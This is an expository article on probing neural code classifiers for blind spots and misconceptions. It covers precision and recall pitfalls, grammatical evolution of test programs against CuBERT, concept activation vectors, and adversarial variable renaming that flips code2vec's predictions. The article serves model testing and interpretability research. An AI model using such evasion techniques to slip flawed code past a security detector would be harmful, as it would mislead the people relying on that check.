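# Finding blind spots and misconceptions in neural code classifiers with generated test programs

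## What is a neural code classifier, and what counts as a blind spot?

A neural code classifier is a neural network that takes source code as input and returns a class, such as "vulnerable" or "safe", usually with a probability. Programmers have long used tools that search code for known mistakes, but specialists have to write the rule for each mistake by hand. *Neural Bug Finding* (Habib and Pradel, 2019) reports that 20 common rules in Error Prone, Google's checking tool for Java, average 170 lines of code each. Developers of a neural classifier instead collect examples of faulty and sound code, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the examples.

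The drawback is that nobody then knows what rule the network applies. Accuracy and similar scores measure how often it is right, but *Do Neural Transformers Learn Human-Defined Concepts?* (2022) points out that they give no insight into what mattered for the answer. Some researchers therefore generate programs, called probing inputs or probes, purely to see how a classifier responds to them. Probes can uncover blind spots, which are describable kinds of programs on which the classifier errs far more often than on other programs. They can also uncover misconceptions, which are features that the classifier treats as evidence for a class although they are irrelevant to it.

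### From source text to a probability

Habib and Pradel define the task for one kind of bug, $k$, as a function $P_k : C \to [0,1]$ that maps a piece of code to the probability that it contains such a bug. In their small network, a preprocessor splits a Java method into tokens (the words and symbols of the language) and keeps the first 50. Each token gets an index in a vocabulary of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, and all rarer tokens share one "unknown" entry. A table turns each index into a list of 50 numbers, called an embedding. The network then computes one number between 0 and 1 from the whole sequence of embeddings, and 0.5 or more counts as "buggy". Later classifiers accept longer inputs and mostly use transformers, the architecture of today's language models, but they follow the same general steps.

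Much of the research on probing concerns two tasks. The first is bug detection, usually for small slips that a compiler accepts. In *Learning and Evaluating Contextual Embedding of Source Code*, Kanade, Maniatis and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned CuBERT, a transformer for code, to detect three of these slips. In a variable misuse, the programmer writes one variable where another belongs, as in `area = width * width`. A wrong binary operator might be `<=` in place of `<`. Swapped operands are the right values in the wrong order. In *DeepBugs*, Pradel and Sen (2018) found `2 % i` in a published JavaScript library where the programmer needed `i % 2`.

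The second task is vulnerability detection. A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) numbers the types; CWE-369 is division by zero. Most researchers try to judge whether a single function is vulnerable from its code alone. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers from leading venues and found this framing in 88% of them. It leaves out context such as the function's callers. One function in their study divides by a parameter called `num_splits`, which is dangerous only if a caller can pass zero.

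### Where the labels come from

Training a classifier takes thousands of programs whose class is already known, and real bugs with a known location are scarce. The easiest solution is to add bugs to working code. Pradel and Sen assumed that most published code is correct, took calls and expressions from 100,000 JavaScript files, and made a faulty copy of each by swapping arguments or changing an operator or operand. Kanade and colleagues did much the same in Python. To create variable-misuse bugs, they replaced one use of a variable with another variable from the same function.

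A static analyser, a tool that inspects code without running it, can also supply the labels. Habib and Pradel ran Error Prone over 112 Java projects and counted a method as buggy if the tool issued a warning. In *Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning* (2018), Russell, Kim and colleagues ran three analysers over more than a million C and C++ functions to label vulnerabilities. Security researchers judged that 149 of the 390 types of finding pointed to a likely vulnerability, and about 6.8% of the functions triggered at least one of those 149. A network trained on such labels learns to imitate the analyser, so it will rarely find what the analyser misses.

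Labels taken from security patches are closer to real attacks. When a project repairs a vulnerability, the function before the repair becomes a "vulnerable" example and the function after it a "safe" one, forming a vulnerable-patched pair. Finding the right patches and functions takes work. For Devign, a dataset of C functions from two open-source projects, the builders filtered code changes by keyword, and four security researchers then spent 600 hours sorting the results, according to *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023). PrimeVul, introduced in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), replaces most of that labour with two rules. A function counts as vulnerable if it is the only one that a security patch changed, or if it matches the description of the flaw in a public vulnerability database. Every large dataset of real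 code still contains some doubtful labels. Formal verification, in which a tool proves properties of the code, gives more reliable labels but requires more computing, according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025).

### Counting the errors

Suppose a classifier examines 10,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable.

| | Output "vulnerable" | Output "safe" |
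|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable function (100) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Safe function (9,900) | 320 false positives | 9,580 true negatives |

A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a miss. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 / (80 + 320) = 20%. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the classifier catches, 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

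$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 + 0.8} = 32\%$$

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 96.6%. A program that always answered "safe" would be right more often, 99% of the time.

Precision also depends on how rare the vulnerable functions are. If the same classifier is tested on 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions, at the same rate of false alarms, it will flag about three of the safe ones, and its precision will rise from 20% to 96%. In PrimeVul, which *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) still used as its common benchmark, about 3% of functions are vulnerable (6,968, against 228,800 benign ones).

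### How a good score can hide a systematic failure

Developers hold back part of their data during training and test the classifier on it. This helps them detect memorising, but a classifier that relies on accidental patterns from data collection can still do well, because the held-out programs were collected the same way and contain the same patterns.

One of Habib and Pradel's 20 classifiers looks for Java classes that define their own `equals` method but not the matching `hashCode`. On a balanced test set, it reached 98% precision and 100% recall. Habib and Pradel found that it flagged every method beginning `public boolean equals(Object`. Every method with the bug begins this way, but so do many correct ones. A random sample of 590 correct methods from a pool of 673,446 contained hardly any of these, so the shortcut almost never failed. On test data with a realistic share of bugs, precision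 was 8%, or about eleven false alarms for every correct one.

Artificial bugs cause a related problem. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) trained a variable-misuse classifier that was close to perfect on inserted bugs. When they replaced the inserted bugs with real ones from GitHub, precision fell by only 7% but recall fell by 56%, so the classifier recognised inserted bugs far better than real ones. When they also added correct code in realistic proportions, precision was 3%. Pradel and Sen, who also used inserted bugs, had higher precision, with 102 of the 150 warnings they inspected in real code pointing to genuine problems. But inspecting warnings doesn't measure how many real bugs the classifier missed.

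Vulnerability classifiers may be responding to the general look of the code. Russell and colleagues trained a simple model that only counts tokens and ignores their order. It drew on the length and complexity of the function and on calls that programmers often misuse, and it reached an F1 of 50%, against 57% for their best neural system. Risse and colleagues likewise came close to leading detectors with word counts alone. Neither result shows what the neural networks do, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025), Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues matched the best of five code language models on PrimeVul (F1 of 20.3% against 20.7%) with a classifier that received only 23 simple measurements, such as the number of loops, casts and `goto` statements. When they changed the measurements, the language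 models' predictions tended to shift by a corresponding amount. This is direct evidence that the models depend on shallow features, at least for models of up to about seven billion parameters trained for this task.

### Blind spots, misconceptions and adversarial examples

The clearest formal definition of a blind spot comes from research on images. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, start from a classifier $f$, a labelled dataset $D$ and a measure of performance $p$, such as recall. A subset $\Psi$ of $D$ is a blind spot if it meets two conditions. A concept that people can understand must unite its members, and performance on it must be far worse than on the rest:

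$$p(f, \Psi) \ll p(f, D \setminus \Psi)$$

The first condition is necessary because any set made up only of a classifier's mistakes has an error rate of 100%. If no description fits the members of that set, it doesn't help predict where the classifier will make its next mistake.

For an invented example in code, take a classifier that looks for division by zero in Python. The remainder operator `%` also fails when its right-hand side is zero, so a visitor who sends "0" can crash this function:

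```python
def slot(request, item_id):
    buckets = int(request["buckets"])
    return item_id % buckets
```

Let ten of the 100 vulnerable functions in the table above be of this kind, and let the classifier catch one of them. It then catches 79 of the other 90. Recall is 10% on the remainder functions and 88% elsewhere, and the overall figure of 80% conceals the gap. Random error would look different. If the 20 misses had fallen by chance among the 100 functions, the odds of nine or more landing on these particular ten would be below one in a million. (Somebody who sorts the errors into thousands of kinds afterwards will find a few lopsided ones by luck, so a suspected blind spot needs a check on fresh programs.)

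That check has to include the programs that the classifier gets right. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that is 90% accurate on pictures of zebras with people. If a search returned only the failures among those pictures, the accuracy would appear to be zero. Their definition is also limited for code because $\Psi$ is part of an existing dataset. If the test set contains no remainder functions, no subset of it will expose the weakness, whereas a generator can produce hundreds of them.

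A misconception concerns the reason for an answer. Say that, in the training data, every repaired function writes a line to a log when it rejects a zero. The classifier may come to treat any call to `log` as evidence of safety, and output "safe" for this:

```python
def rate(request, total):
    log.info("computing rate")
    return total / int(request["n"])
```

The log line has no bearing on whether `n` is zero. But the same feature yields correct answers on held-out repaired functions, so the problem doesn't show up in the test score. The misconception produces a blind spot for vulnerable functions that write to a log. The blind spot for `%` could have a simpler cause, such as too few remainder functions in the training data. Habib and Pradel found a real misconception in a classifier for Java calls that depend on the computer's default text encoding. The standard method `getBytes` is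 often such a call, and the classifier had learned to flag the name itself, even where a programmer had defined an unrelated method called `getBytes`.

An adversarial example is a single input crafted to cause a wrong answer. For code, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, require that the altered program still behave like the original. If the invented classifier correctly flags `return total / int(request["n"])` in a function without a log line, but passes the same function after `total` is renamed to `zq` throughout, the renamed function is an adversarial example. Yefet and colleagues renamed variables to fool code2vec, a network that predicts a method's name. It labelled a sorting method `sort` with a probability of 98.5%. After they renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted `contains` with a probability of 99.97%.

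One such flip is little evidence of how the classifier performs on any describable kind of program, but it can provide a hypothesis to test. When Yefet and colleagues added an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` to the same method, code2vec predicted `escape`, which suggests that the network associates that variable name with code for escaping text. Finding out whether it does so generally would require testing many programs that contain the name.

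### Why following a gradient does not yield a program

The standard way to find a failure in an image classifier is to follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output fastest. Every pixel is a number, so a small step in that direction produces another image. Source code doesn't allow such small steps. Token 417 may be `while` and token 418 `return`, with nothing in between. Yefet and colleagues note that the gradient with respect to such a discrete input is zero.

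One can take the gradient one stage later, at the embeddings, where the input has become a vector $z$ of ordinary numbers. With $J$ as the error to reduce and $\eta$ as the size of the step, the update is

$$z' = z - \eta \, \nabla_z J(z)$$

However, $z'$ does not correspond to any program. In Habib and Pradel's network, 50 tokens with 1,000 possible values each give at most $10^{150}$ sequences. These are isolated points in a continuous space of 2,500 dimensions, and a step along the gradient lands between them. Moving each token to its nearest neighbour in the embedding table gives a sequence of tokens again, but the change may no longer have the desired effect. The table also contains no grammar, so the new sequence may have an operator where a bracket is required. Saletta and Ferretti (2022) point out in *A Grammar-based Evolutionary Approach for Assessing Deep Neural Source Code Classifiers*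 that known methods can find the vector of an adversarial example, but somebody still has to build the source code that goes with it.

Gradients do help where any substitute is grammatical, as with variable names. Yefet and colleagues compute a gradient over the whole vocabulary of names, pick the name with the largest value, rename the variable, run the model again and repeat. Their method made the model give the answer they chose in up to 89% of cases. But it can only rename variables and add unused declarations, so it cannot turn a sequence of statements into a loop.

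A common explanation for all this, that code cannot be recovered from the vectors that encode it, holds only for some classifiers. Russell and colleagues replace every identifier with one placeholder before the network receives the code, so the original names are lost. The explanation is wrong for the decoder-only transformers behind most current language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, two different token sequences never produce the same internal state in these models. It also gives an algorithm that recovers the exact text by trying candidate tokens at each position until the computed state matches the observed one. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that recovery in such a network has a single correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

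These results apply to vectors produced from real text. The vector at the end of a gradient step usually doesn't correspond to any text, so even a perfect inversion algorithm couldn't recover one. A search can avoid this problem by building programs that obey the grammar from the start, running each one through the classifier, and using the resulting probabilities to choose which programs to vary next.

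## How can evolved programs map a classifier's behaviour?

Evolutionary search improves a set of candidates, called the population, by varying them and keeping the better ones. Each candidate is an individual, and its fitness is a number that measures how good it is. One round of scoring, choosing parents and producing offspring is a generation. When researchers probe a code classifier this way, the individuals are programs and their fitness comes from the classifier's output. The researchers need only the probability the classifier returns for each program, not the network's weights or gradients.

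Grammatical evolution keeps every program grammatical by varying a list of integers, which a formal grammar then translates into a program.

### Decoding a list of integers

A grammar is a set of rewriting rules. This one generates small arithmetic expressions (the colon stands for division), and the numbers in brackets label the options of each rule:

```
<expr> ::= <expr> <op> <expr> (0) | <var> (1)
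<op>   ::= + (0) | - (1) | * (2) | : (3)
<var>  ::= x (0) | y (1) | z (2)
```

The symbols in angle brackets are non-terminals, which the decoder still has to expand. All other symbols are terminals and appear in the finished text. The decoder starts from `<expr>` and always expands the leftmost non-terminal. If that non-terminal has $n$ options and the next integer in the list is $c$, the decoder picks option

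$$r = c \bmod n$$

which is the remainder when $c$ is divided by $n$. Saletta, in *Artificial Intelligence for Program Comprehension*, her doctoral thesis, gives the list 14, 7, 5, 12, 3, 9 as an example. It decodes to `z+x`:

| Integer | Expands | Option | Text so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | `<expr>` | 14 mod 2 = 0 | `<expr> <op> <expr>` |
| 7 | `<expr>` | 7 mod 2 = 1 | `<var> <op> <expr>` |
| 5 | `<var>` | 5 mod 3 = 2 | `z <op> <expr>` |
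| 12 | `<op>` | 12 mod 4 = 0 | `z + <expr>` |
| 3 | `<expr>` | 3 mod 2 = 1 | `z + <var>` |
| 9 | `<var>` | 9 mod 3 = 0 | `z + x` |

Changing 14 to 16 has no effect, because both leave remainder 0. If 14 changes to 15, the first `<expr>` becomes a `<var>`, the 7 selects `y`, and decoding stops with four integers unused, so the whole expression is reduced to `y`. As *Evolution of Scikit-Learn Pipelines with Dynamic Structured Grammatical Evolution* (2020) explains, the integers in such a list don't belong to particular non-terminals, so changing one can easily affect every later step. This hinders a search that relies on small improvements.

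Dynamic structured grammatical evolution (DSGE) gives each non-terminal a list of its own. The same expression then looks like this:

| Non-terminal | List for `z+x` |
|---|---|
| `<expr>` | 0, 1, 1 |
| `<op>` | 0 |
| `<var>` | 2, 0 |

Each integer is now the number of an option, and the decoder takes the next integer from the list for the non-terminal it is expanding. A mutation replaces one integer with another valid one. Changing the 0 in the `<op>` list to 1 gives `z-x` and changes nothing else, so an experimenter can mutate only a program's operators, or only its variable names. Mutations in the `<expr>` list can still be drastic. For example, changing its first 0 to 1 leaves only `z`.

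A mutation can also make an expression longer than its lists allow. If the `<expr>` list becomes 0, 0, 1, the left half of the expression splits again and the decoder runs out of integers. *Towards the Evolution of Multi-Layered Neural Networks* (Assunção, Lourenço and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version of DSGE in which the decoder then adds random integers to the lists that are too short. Once the expression reaches a maximum depth, the decoder may choose only options that don't lead back to the same non-terminal, so the expression can't grow forever.

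Crossover combines two parents by exchanging whole lists. Suppose the second parent is `y*y`, with the lists 0, 1, 1 for `<expr>`, 2 for `<op>` and 1, 1 for `<var>`. If the parents exchange their `<op>` lists, the offspring are `z*x` and `y+y`. The search can choose each parent by tournament, drawing a few individuals at random and taking the fittest. It may also copy the best individuals unchanged into the next generation so that good programs aren't lost.

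### Three classifiers and three targets

Saletta and Ferretti used DSGE to probe CuBERT, a transformer with the same structure as the language model BERT-large (24 layers of 1,024 units). Kanade and colleagues had pre-trained CuBERT on 7.4 million Python files from GitHub to fill in hidden tokens and predict whether one line of code follows another. Saletta and Ferretti used three copies, fine-tuned to detect variable misuses, wrong binary operators and swapped operands respectively. Each copy returns a value $v$ between 0 and 1, with a threshold of 0.5.

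Their grammar produces a tiny part of Python. Every program is a function called `sub_xy` with the parameters `x` and `y`, and its body can contain only integer arithmetic, assignments, `return`, `if`, `if`-`else` and `while`. For each classifier they set the search three goals, which were to maximise $v$, to minimise $v$, and to minimise $|0.5 - v|$. The last one leads to the decision boundary, where the classifier has no preference for either class. (The fitness need not be the final output. It can also measure how strongly a chosen concept shows in the network's internal state.)

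The search ran ten times for each combination of classifier and goal, with 50 programs evolving over 50 generations. The 90 runs scored up to 225,000 programs in total, all on a single desktop graphics card. The search used Lourenço's *sge3*, a public implementation of DSGE. Each tournament had three programs, and the ten best programs carried over to the next generation. The crossover probability was 0.9, the mutation probability was 0.1 and the maximum depth was 25.

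The search reached all three goals for all three classifiers, and the decision boundary took the most generations to reach. So even this minimal language contains programs for which CuBERT's output is close to 0, close to 1 or near the decision boundary. A program with an output near 1 may not resemble real members of that class, because a search that rewards only the output does not select for inputs that make sense. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes evolved pictures that people cannot recognise, but which image classifiers labelled as familiar objects with at least 99.6% certainty.

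It's also unclear how much evolution contributed, because Saletta and Ferretti report no comparison with random programs from the same grammar. Evolution did help in a related experiment on code2vec, the network that predicts method names. In *Searching for Quality*, Applis, Marang and Panichella (2023) transformed Java programs to lower code2vec's F1 score. In the same amount of time, genetic search lowered it by 10% and random search by 3%. But newer work suggests the comparison is still needed. Many current systems evolve code by asking a language model to vary and recombine programs, and *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that much simpler methods are competitive with these systems, including one that just samples programs independently and keeps the best.

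### Moving away from the boundary

The second phase of the study asks which parts of a program move the output. Saletta and Ferretti started from the ten boundary programs they had evolved for each classifier. From each program they made ten neighbours in a single step, mutating only chosen elements, and every element of the chosen kind had a 50% chance of changing. These are the average changes in the output:

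| Elements that could change | Variable misuse | Swapped operands | Wrong operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names | 0.445 | 0.274 | 0.146 |
| Arithmetic operators | 0.186 | 0.108 | 0.259 |
| Both, plus integers and comparison operators | 0.470 | 0.379 | 0.335 |

An output that starts at 0.5 can move by at most 0.5, so an average change of 0.445 means that new variable names usually pushed the variable-misuse classifier almost to one end of its range. As the tasks would suggest, names had much less effect on the wrong-operator classifier, which responded more to arithmetic operators.

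However, the edits were large. In one published example, the mutation changed seven of the 14 occurrences of variable names. The first line went from `y=y+6` to `div_=rem_+6`, although the function never assigns `rem_` a value. The same program has only four arithmetic operators, and the operator mutation changed two of them. The rows of the table therefore compare different amounts of editing as well as different kinds.

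A second experiment used smaller steps. In each round, the search kept the three best programs and made four mutated copies of each, with about one change per copy. It did this for up to five rounds, aiming for an output of either 0 or 1, and nearly always got there. Swapped operands took more steps than variable misuse, and reaching 0 required longer programs than reaching 1. The average changes were:

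| Element | Variable misuse | Swapped operands | Wrong operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between a variable and a number | 0.273 | 0.173 | 0.052 |
| Integers | 0.148 | 0.032 | 0.084 |
| Variable names | 0.352 | 0.225 | 0.085 |
| Arithmetic operators | 0.214 | 0.125 | 0.062 |
| Comparison operators | 0.223 | 0.020 | 0.202 |

Saletta and Ferretti illustrate the procedure with a function that starts near the boundary, at 0.4825. They don't say which of the three classifiers produced the values.

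```python
def sub_xy(x, y):
    w = 2
    z = 3
    x = z - y
```

The search was aiming for 0 and changed only the last line:

| Last line | Output |
|---|---|
| `x = z - y` | 0.4825 |
| `x = z - x` | 0.0078 |
| `x = z + x` | 0.0042 |
| `y = z + x` | 0.0018 |

The first edit causes nearly all of the drop in output, and the other two together lower it by only 0.006. The search also tried `x = z - 2`, `x = 2 - x` and `x = z - w`, but discarded them because their outputs were all above 0.98. The last of these differs by only one token from `x = z - x`, which has an output of 0.0078. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) introduces DeepJanus, a tool that deliberately collects such pairs of similar inputs with different outcomes and uses them to describe where a system's behaviour changes.

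For integer inputs, all seven versions of `sub_xy` do the same thing. Each one assigns a few local variables and returns nothing. The classifier's outputs for them range from 0.0018 to above 0.98, but this doesn't show that it is wrong about any of them, because no version has a correct answer to compare against.

### Sensitivity and error

Let $f(p)$ be the classifier's output for a program $p$, and let $m(p)$ be the program after a mutation. The tables above report sensitivity, the average distance that the output moves:

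$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{mean of } |f(m(p)) - f(p)|$$

To measure error, one also needs the correct class $y(p)$, which must come from somewhere other than the classifier. If $\hat{y}(p)$ is the class that the classifier assigns, then

$$\text{error} = \text{share of programs with } \hat{y}(p) \neq y(p)$$

A classifier can be highly sensitive to a change and still have low error. Suppose replacing `<` with `>` in a working loop introduces a bug, and a bug detector's output for "buggy" rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The detector is highly sensitive to that operator, and it is right about both versions. A detector whose output stays at 0.1 is insensitive to the operator and misses the bug.

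The evolved programs have no correct label $y(p)$, because a variable misuse is a departure from what the programmer intended, and no programmer intended anything with this code. For example, one program contains the loop `while y!=y`, which never starts if `y` is an integer, and other loops that can never run because they come directly after a `return`. Saletta and Ferretti acknowledge that ground truth is hard to establish for programs without a predetermined function, and write that they are therefore interested in how the classifier's output varies, whatever the correct label.

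They interpret the results less carefully. They state that the permitted mutations guarantee an unchanged class, so the method can find adversarial examples where the ground truth is known. Saletta repeats the argument in her thesis but omits the condition that the ground truth is known. For these three tasks, however, the mutations don't guarantee an unchanged class. Kanade and colleagues created variable misuses for CuBERT's training data by replacing one variable with another, and wrong-operator bugs by replacing operators. If the output jumps after an edit of this kind, the classifier may be responding correctly to a real change of class.

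Unlike the other changes, changing an integer, such as a 5 to a 6, cannot introduce any of the three bugs. Saletta and Ferretti observe that integer changes mostly left the classification alone, and consider this correct. The average movement was only 0.032 for swapped operands, but it was 0.148 for variable misuse, about two fifths of the effect of changing variable names. The variable misuse result is the closest thing in the study to evidence of a misconception. The evidence is weak, because a slight change is enough to reclassify a program at the boundary, and the programs are nothing like the code CuBERT was trained on.

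Saletta and Ferretti counted no errors, so their study doesn't establish any blind spots, although one of its headings uses the term. Their method can help researchers decide where to look for them.

### Is the wrong-operator classifier biased?

In the experiment with several steps, comparison operators such as `<` and `==` changed the wrong-operator classifier's output by 0.202 on average, while arithmetic operators such as `+` and `-` changed it by only 0.062. Saletta and Ferretti call this somewhat unexpected and write that it could perhaps point to a bias in the training process.

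In the single-step experiment, by contrast, changing arithmetic operators moved the same classifier's output by 0.259, more than changing variable names did. Saletta and Ferretti changed comparison operators only together with names, integers and arithmetic operators, which moved the output by 0.335, so it's impossible to tell from these data which kind of operator has the larger effect in a single step.

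Differences in setup could explain some of the discrepancy. The single-step mutation changed about half of the arithmetic operators at once, whereas the later experiment changed roughly one element at a time. The later experiment also moved programs away from the boundary, where an edit in the desired direction can move the output only a little further. In the `sub_xy` example, replacing `-` with `+` lowered the output by just 0.0036, but the output had already fallen to 0.0078. The same edit might have had a much larger effect when the output was 0.4825. An average over several steps therefore depends partly on when each kind of edit occurred. Saletta and Ferretti also report only averages, from ten starting programs per classifier, so it's hard to say how much of the gap between 0.202 and 0.062 is due to chance.

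Even if the gap is real, it may be harmless. The task also covers comparison operators. *CuBERT ETH Py150 Benchmarks*, an unofficial copy of CuBERT's fine-tuning data, gives replacing `==` with `!=` as its example of a wrong-operator bug, so a good detector has to react to such changes. In code this strange, comparisons may also offer more evidence of a bug than arithmetic does. No reader could say whether `x=6-5` should have been `x=6+5`, but a loop that compares a variable with itself looks suspicious in any program.

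A detector run on real code also focused on comparisons. He and colleagues built their own wrong-operator detector on CuBERT, trained it on inserted bugs and then on real ones, and ran it on over a thousand current GitHub projects. Most of its warnings concerned `==`, `!=`, `is` or `is not`. In a random sample of 100 warnings, six were bugs, 80 were breaches of good practice, such as using `==` to compare with `None`, and 14 were false alarms. The detector had learned to flag those breaches because the real bugs in its training data included developers' past corrections of them. Saletta and Ferretti probed a different model, so this finding can't explain their result, but it does show that a detector can pay special attention to comparisons because programmers make many of their corrections there.

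CuBERT's labelled data could be used to test directly whether low sensitivity to arithmetic operators indicates a blind spot. The wrong-operator set has 251,804 test functions, and each faulty one is labelled with the original operator and its replacement. Recall could therefore be calculated separately for comparison and arithmetic operators by running the classifier on the whole set. If it caught 90% of the wrong comparison operators and 60% of the wrong arithmetic operators, it would have a blind spot for arithmetic, and the low sensitivity would have been a warning of it. If recall were about equal, the difference in sensitivity would not matter in practice for inserted bugs. The correct functions also need to be checked for false alarms, since a classifier that flags comparisons too readily would raise more of them on functions with many comparisons.

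One could check for a misconception by rewriting `a < b` as `b > a` in correct functions. The two are equivalent for integers, so the functions stay correct and the classifier's answer should not change. If it often changed to "wrong operator", the classifier would be responding to the symbol rather than to what it does in the program.

Neither test would show that the training process caused the gap. Testing that would require counting how often each kind of operator appears among the faulty examples in the 459,400 training functions, training a second copy of the classifier with equal shares of each kind, and checking whether the gap shrinks. If the gap persisted, that would suggest another cause, such as arithmetic mistakes being harder to recognise from the surrounding code.

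The result should also hold for bugs that programmers made themselves. He and colleagues collected a test set of 491 real wrong-operator bugs and 41,303 correct functions. A CuBERT-based detector that they had trained only on inserted bugs found 49% of the real ones, and about one in ten of its warnings was right. These error figures combine all operators. Sorting the 491 bugs by operator would show whether the ones the detector missed are mainly arithmetic mistakes.

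## How can probes be aimed at a suspected misconception?

A search that rewards only the classifier's output finds programs that change the output but doesn't explain why they do. Researchers often already suspect a reason. For example, they might suspect that a division-by-zero detector treats any cast to integer (an expression such as `(int) x`, which turns a value into a whole number) as a sign of danger. To test this, they need programs with many casts and programs with few, and each group must include programs with and without the flaw.

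In *Do Neural Transformers Learn Human-Defined Concepts?*, Ferretti and Saletta, who also evolved the Python programs for CuBERT, describe a search that can aim probes at a suspected misconception. Its fitness function measures how strongly a chosen concept is present inside the network, where a concept is any property of code that a person can name. They adapted a method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017).

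### Turning a concept into a direction

A layer of a neural network converts its input into $m$ numbers called activations, which are the coordinates of a point in $m$-dimensional space. Kim and colleagues collect examples of a concept, such as pictures of striped things, along with random pictures. They record each picture's activations at one layer and fit a linear separator between the two sets, which is a line in two dimensions and a flat boundary (a hyperplane) in more. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the concept's side.

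Any new program then has a signed distance from the separator. If $a$ is the program's list of activations, $v$ is the concept activation vector scaled to length 1, and $b$ is a constant, the distance is

$$d(a) = v \cdot a + b$$

A positive distance puts the program on the concept's side, and Ferretti and Saletta take a larger distance to mean a stronger presence of the concept. They define a classifier's sensitivity to the concept as

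$$S = \frac{|\{x \in X : d(a_x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

where $X$ is a sample of vulnerable programs that the classifier also calls vulnerable. $S$ is the share of these programs on the concept's side.

In an invented example, a layer has only two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the separator for "contains a cast" is $d = 0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2 - 2$. The rest of the network turns the activations into a score $h$, and a score above zero means "vulnerable".

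| Method | Activations | Distance $d$ | Score $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| B | (5, 0) | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| C | (2, 2) | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| D | (0, 3) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| E | (1, 1) | −0.6 | 2.2 |

Four of the five methods are on the concept's side, so $S = 0.8$. Yet this classifier ignores the concept, because its score, $h = 0.8a_1 - 0.6a_2 + 2$, stays the same when a method moves along $v$. If method E moves one unit along $v$, to (1.6, 1.8), its distance rises from −0.6 to 0.4, but its score is still 2.2.

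Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how steeply the score rises in the direction of the concept, $\nabla h(a) \cdot v$. Their sensitivity score is the share of a class's examples for which this slope is positive. In the example, the slope is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 for every method. Ferretti and Saletta derived $S$ from this approach but left out the slope. Their formula therefore measures how common a concept is among correctly flagged programs, which may be unrelated to the concept's influence on the answer.

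### Four concepts in two vulnerability classifiers

Ferretti and Saletta fine-tuned two copies of a CuBERT model pre-trained on Java, one to detect division by zero (CWE-369) and the other to detect memory allocation with an excessive size (CWE-789). The examples came from the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of Java code that the US National Security Agency developed, with flawed and flawless methods sorted by CWE number. Each vulnerable example was a single method that contained the whole flaw and was no longer than 512 tokens, CuBERT's limit.

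They then chose four concepts:

- **Cast to integer:** the method contains at least one.
- **Square brackets:** the method contains 12 or more, a sign of many array accesses.
- **Cyclomatic complexity:** the method scores above 10, counting one point for the method itself and one for each conditional, `case` or `default` block, loop and Boolean condition.
- **Many-to-many:** the method takes at least one array and returns an array.

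They considered the first two relevant to a human expert's search for these vulnerabilities and the other two unrelated. A detector could reasonably give casts some weight because a cast can create a zero divisor, as `(int) 0.5` does in Java by evaluating to 0. But a detector that counted twelve square brackets as evidence of division by zero would have a misconception.

A fifth "concept" was a random split of the methods, used as a control. According to the published reviews of *Do Neural Transformers Learn Human-Defined Concepts?*, Ferretti and Saletta added it after a reviewer asked for more baselines. The reviewer also wanted ablation studies, which remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. Ferretti and Saletta declined, mostly because they measured whole layers, which they could not cleanly remove from the network.

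Each of the 1,024 units in a CuBERT layer has 512 outputs, so one program produces 524,288 activations per layer. Ferretti and Saletta fitted separators at all 24 layers, with ten runs for each concept. The separators were about 91% accurate for high complexity at all layers, and 80% to 90% accurate for casts, depending on the layer. For the random split, they were about 50% accurate. The activations therefore contain information about the real concepts, although a network can contain information without ever using it for its answer.

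The values of $S$, each from 100 correctly flagged vulnerable methods, were:

| Concept | CWE-369 | CWE-789 |
|---|---|---|
| Cast to integer | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Square brackets | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Many-to-many | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Random | 0.51 | 0.49 |

A value of 1.00 means that all 100 methods were on the cast side of the separator. This would also happen if nearly all of Juliet's vulnerable methods contain casts and the classifier doesn't use them. The formula therefore doesn't support Ferretti and Saletta's conclusion that a cast has a much stronger positive effect on the decision than the many-to-many relation.

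For the same reason, 0.5 is not a neutral value here. Suppose 15% of the vulnerable methods take and return arrays, but only 5% of the safe ones do. Then 0.15 would be a high value for the many-to-many concept. Interpreting $S$ therefore requires the share of safe methods on the concept's side, but Ferretti and Saletta calculated $S$ only for vulnerable ones. The random control shows that the procedure doesn't produce high values from meaningless labels, but it cannot show that a high value for a real concept reflects influence.

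### Evolving programs along the direction

The second experiment concerns the classifiers' answers. Ferretti and Saletta again evolved programs with DSGE, but in a simplified Java grammar and with the signed distance as fitness. For each concept, they picked the layer with the most accurate separator. They fed each evolved program to CuBERT and used its activations at that layer to compute the distance.

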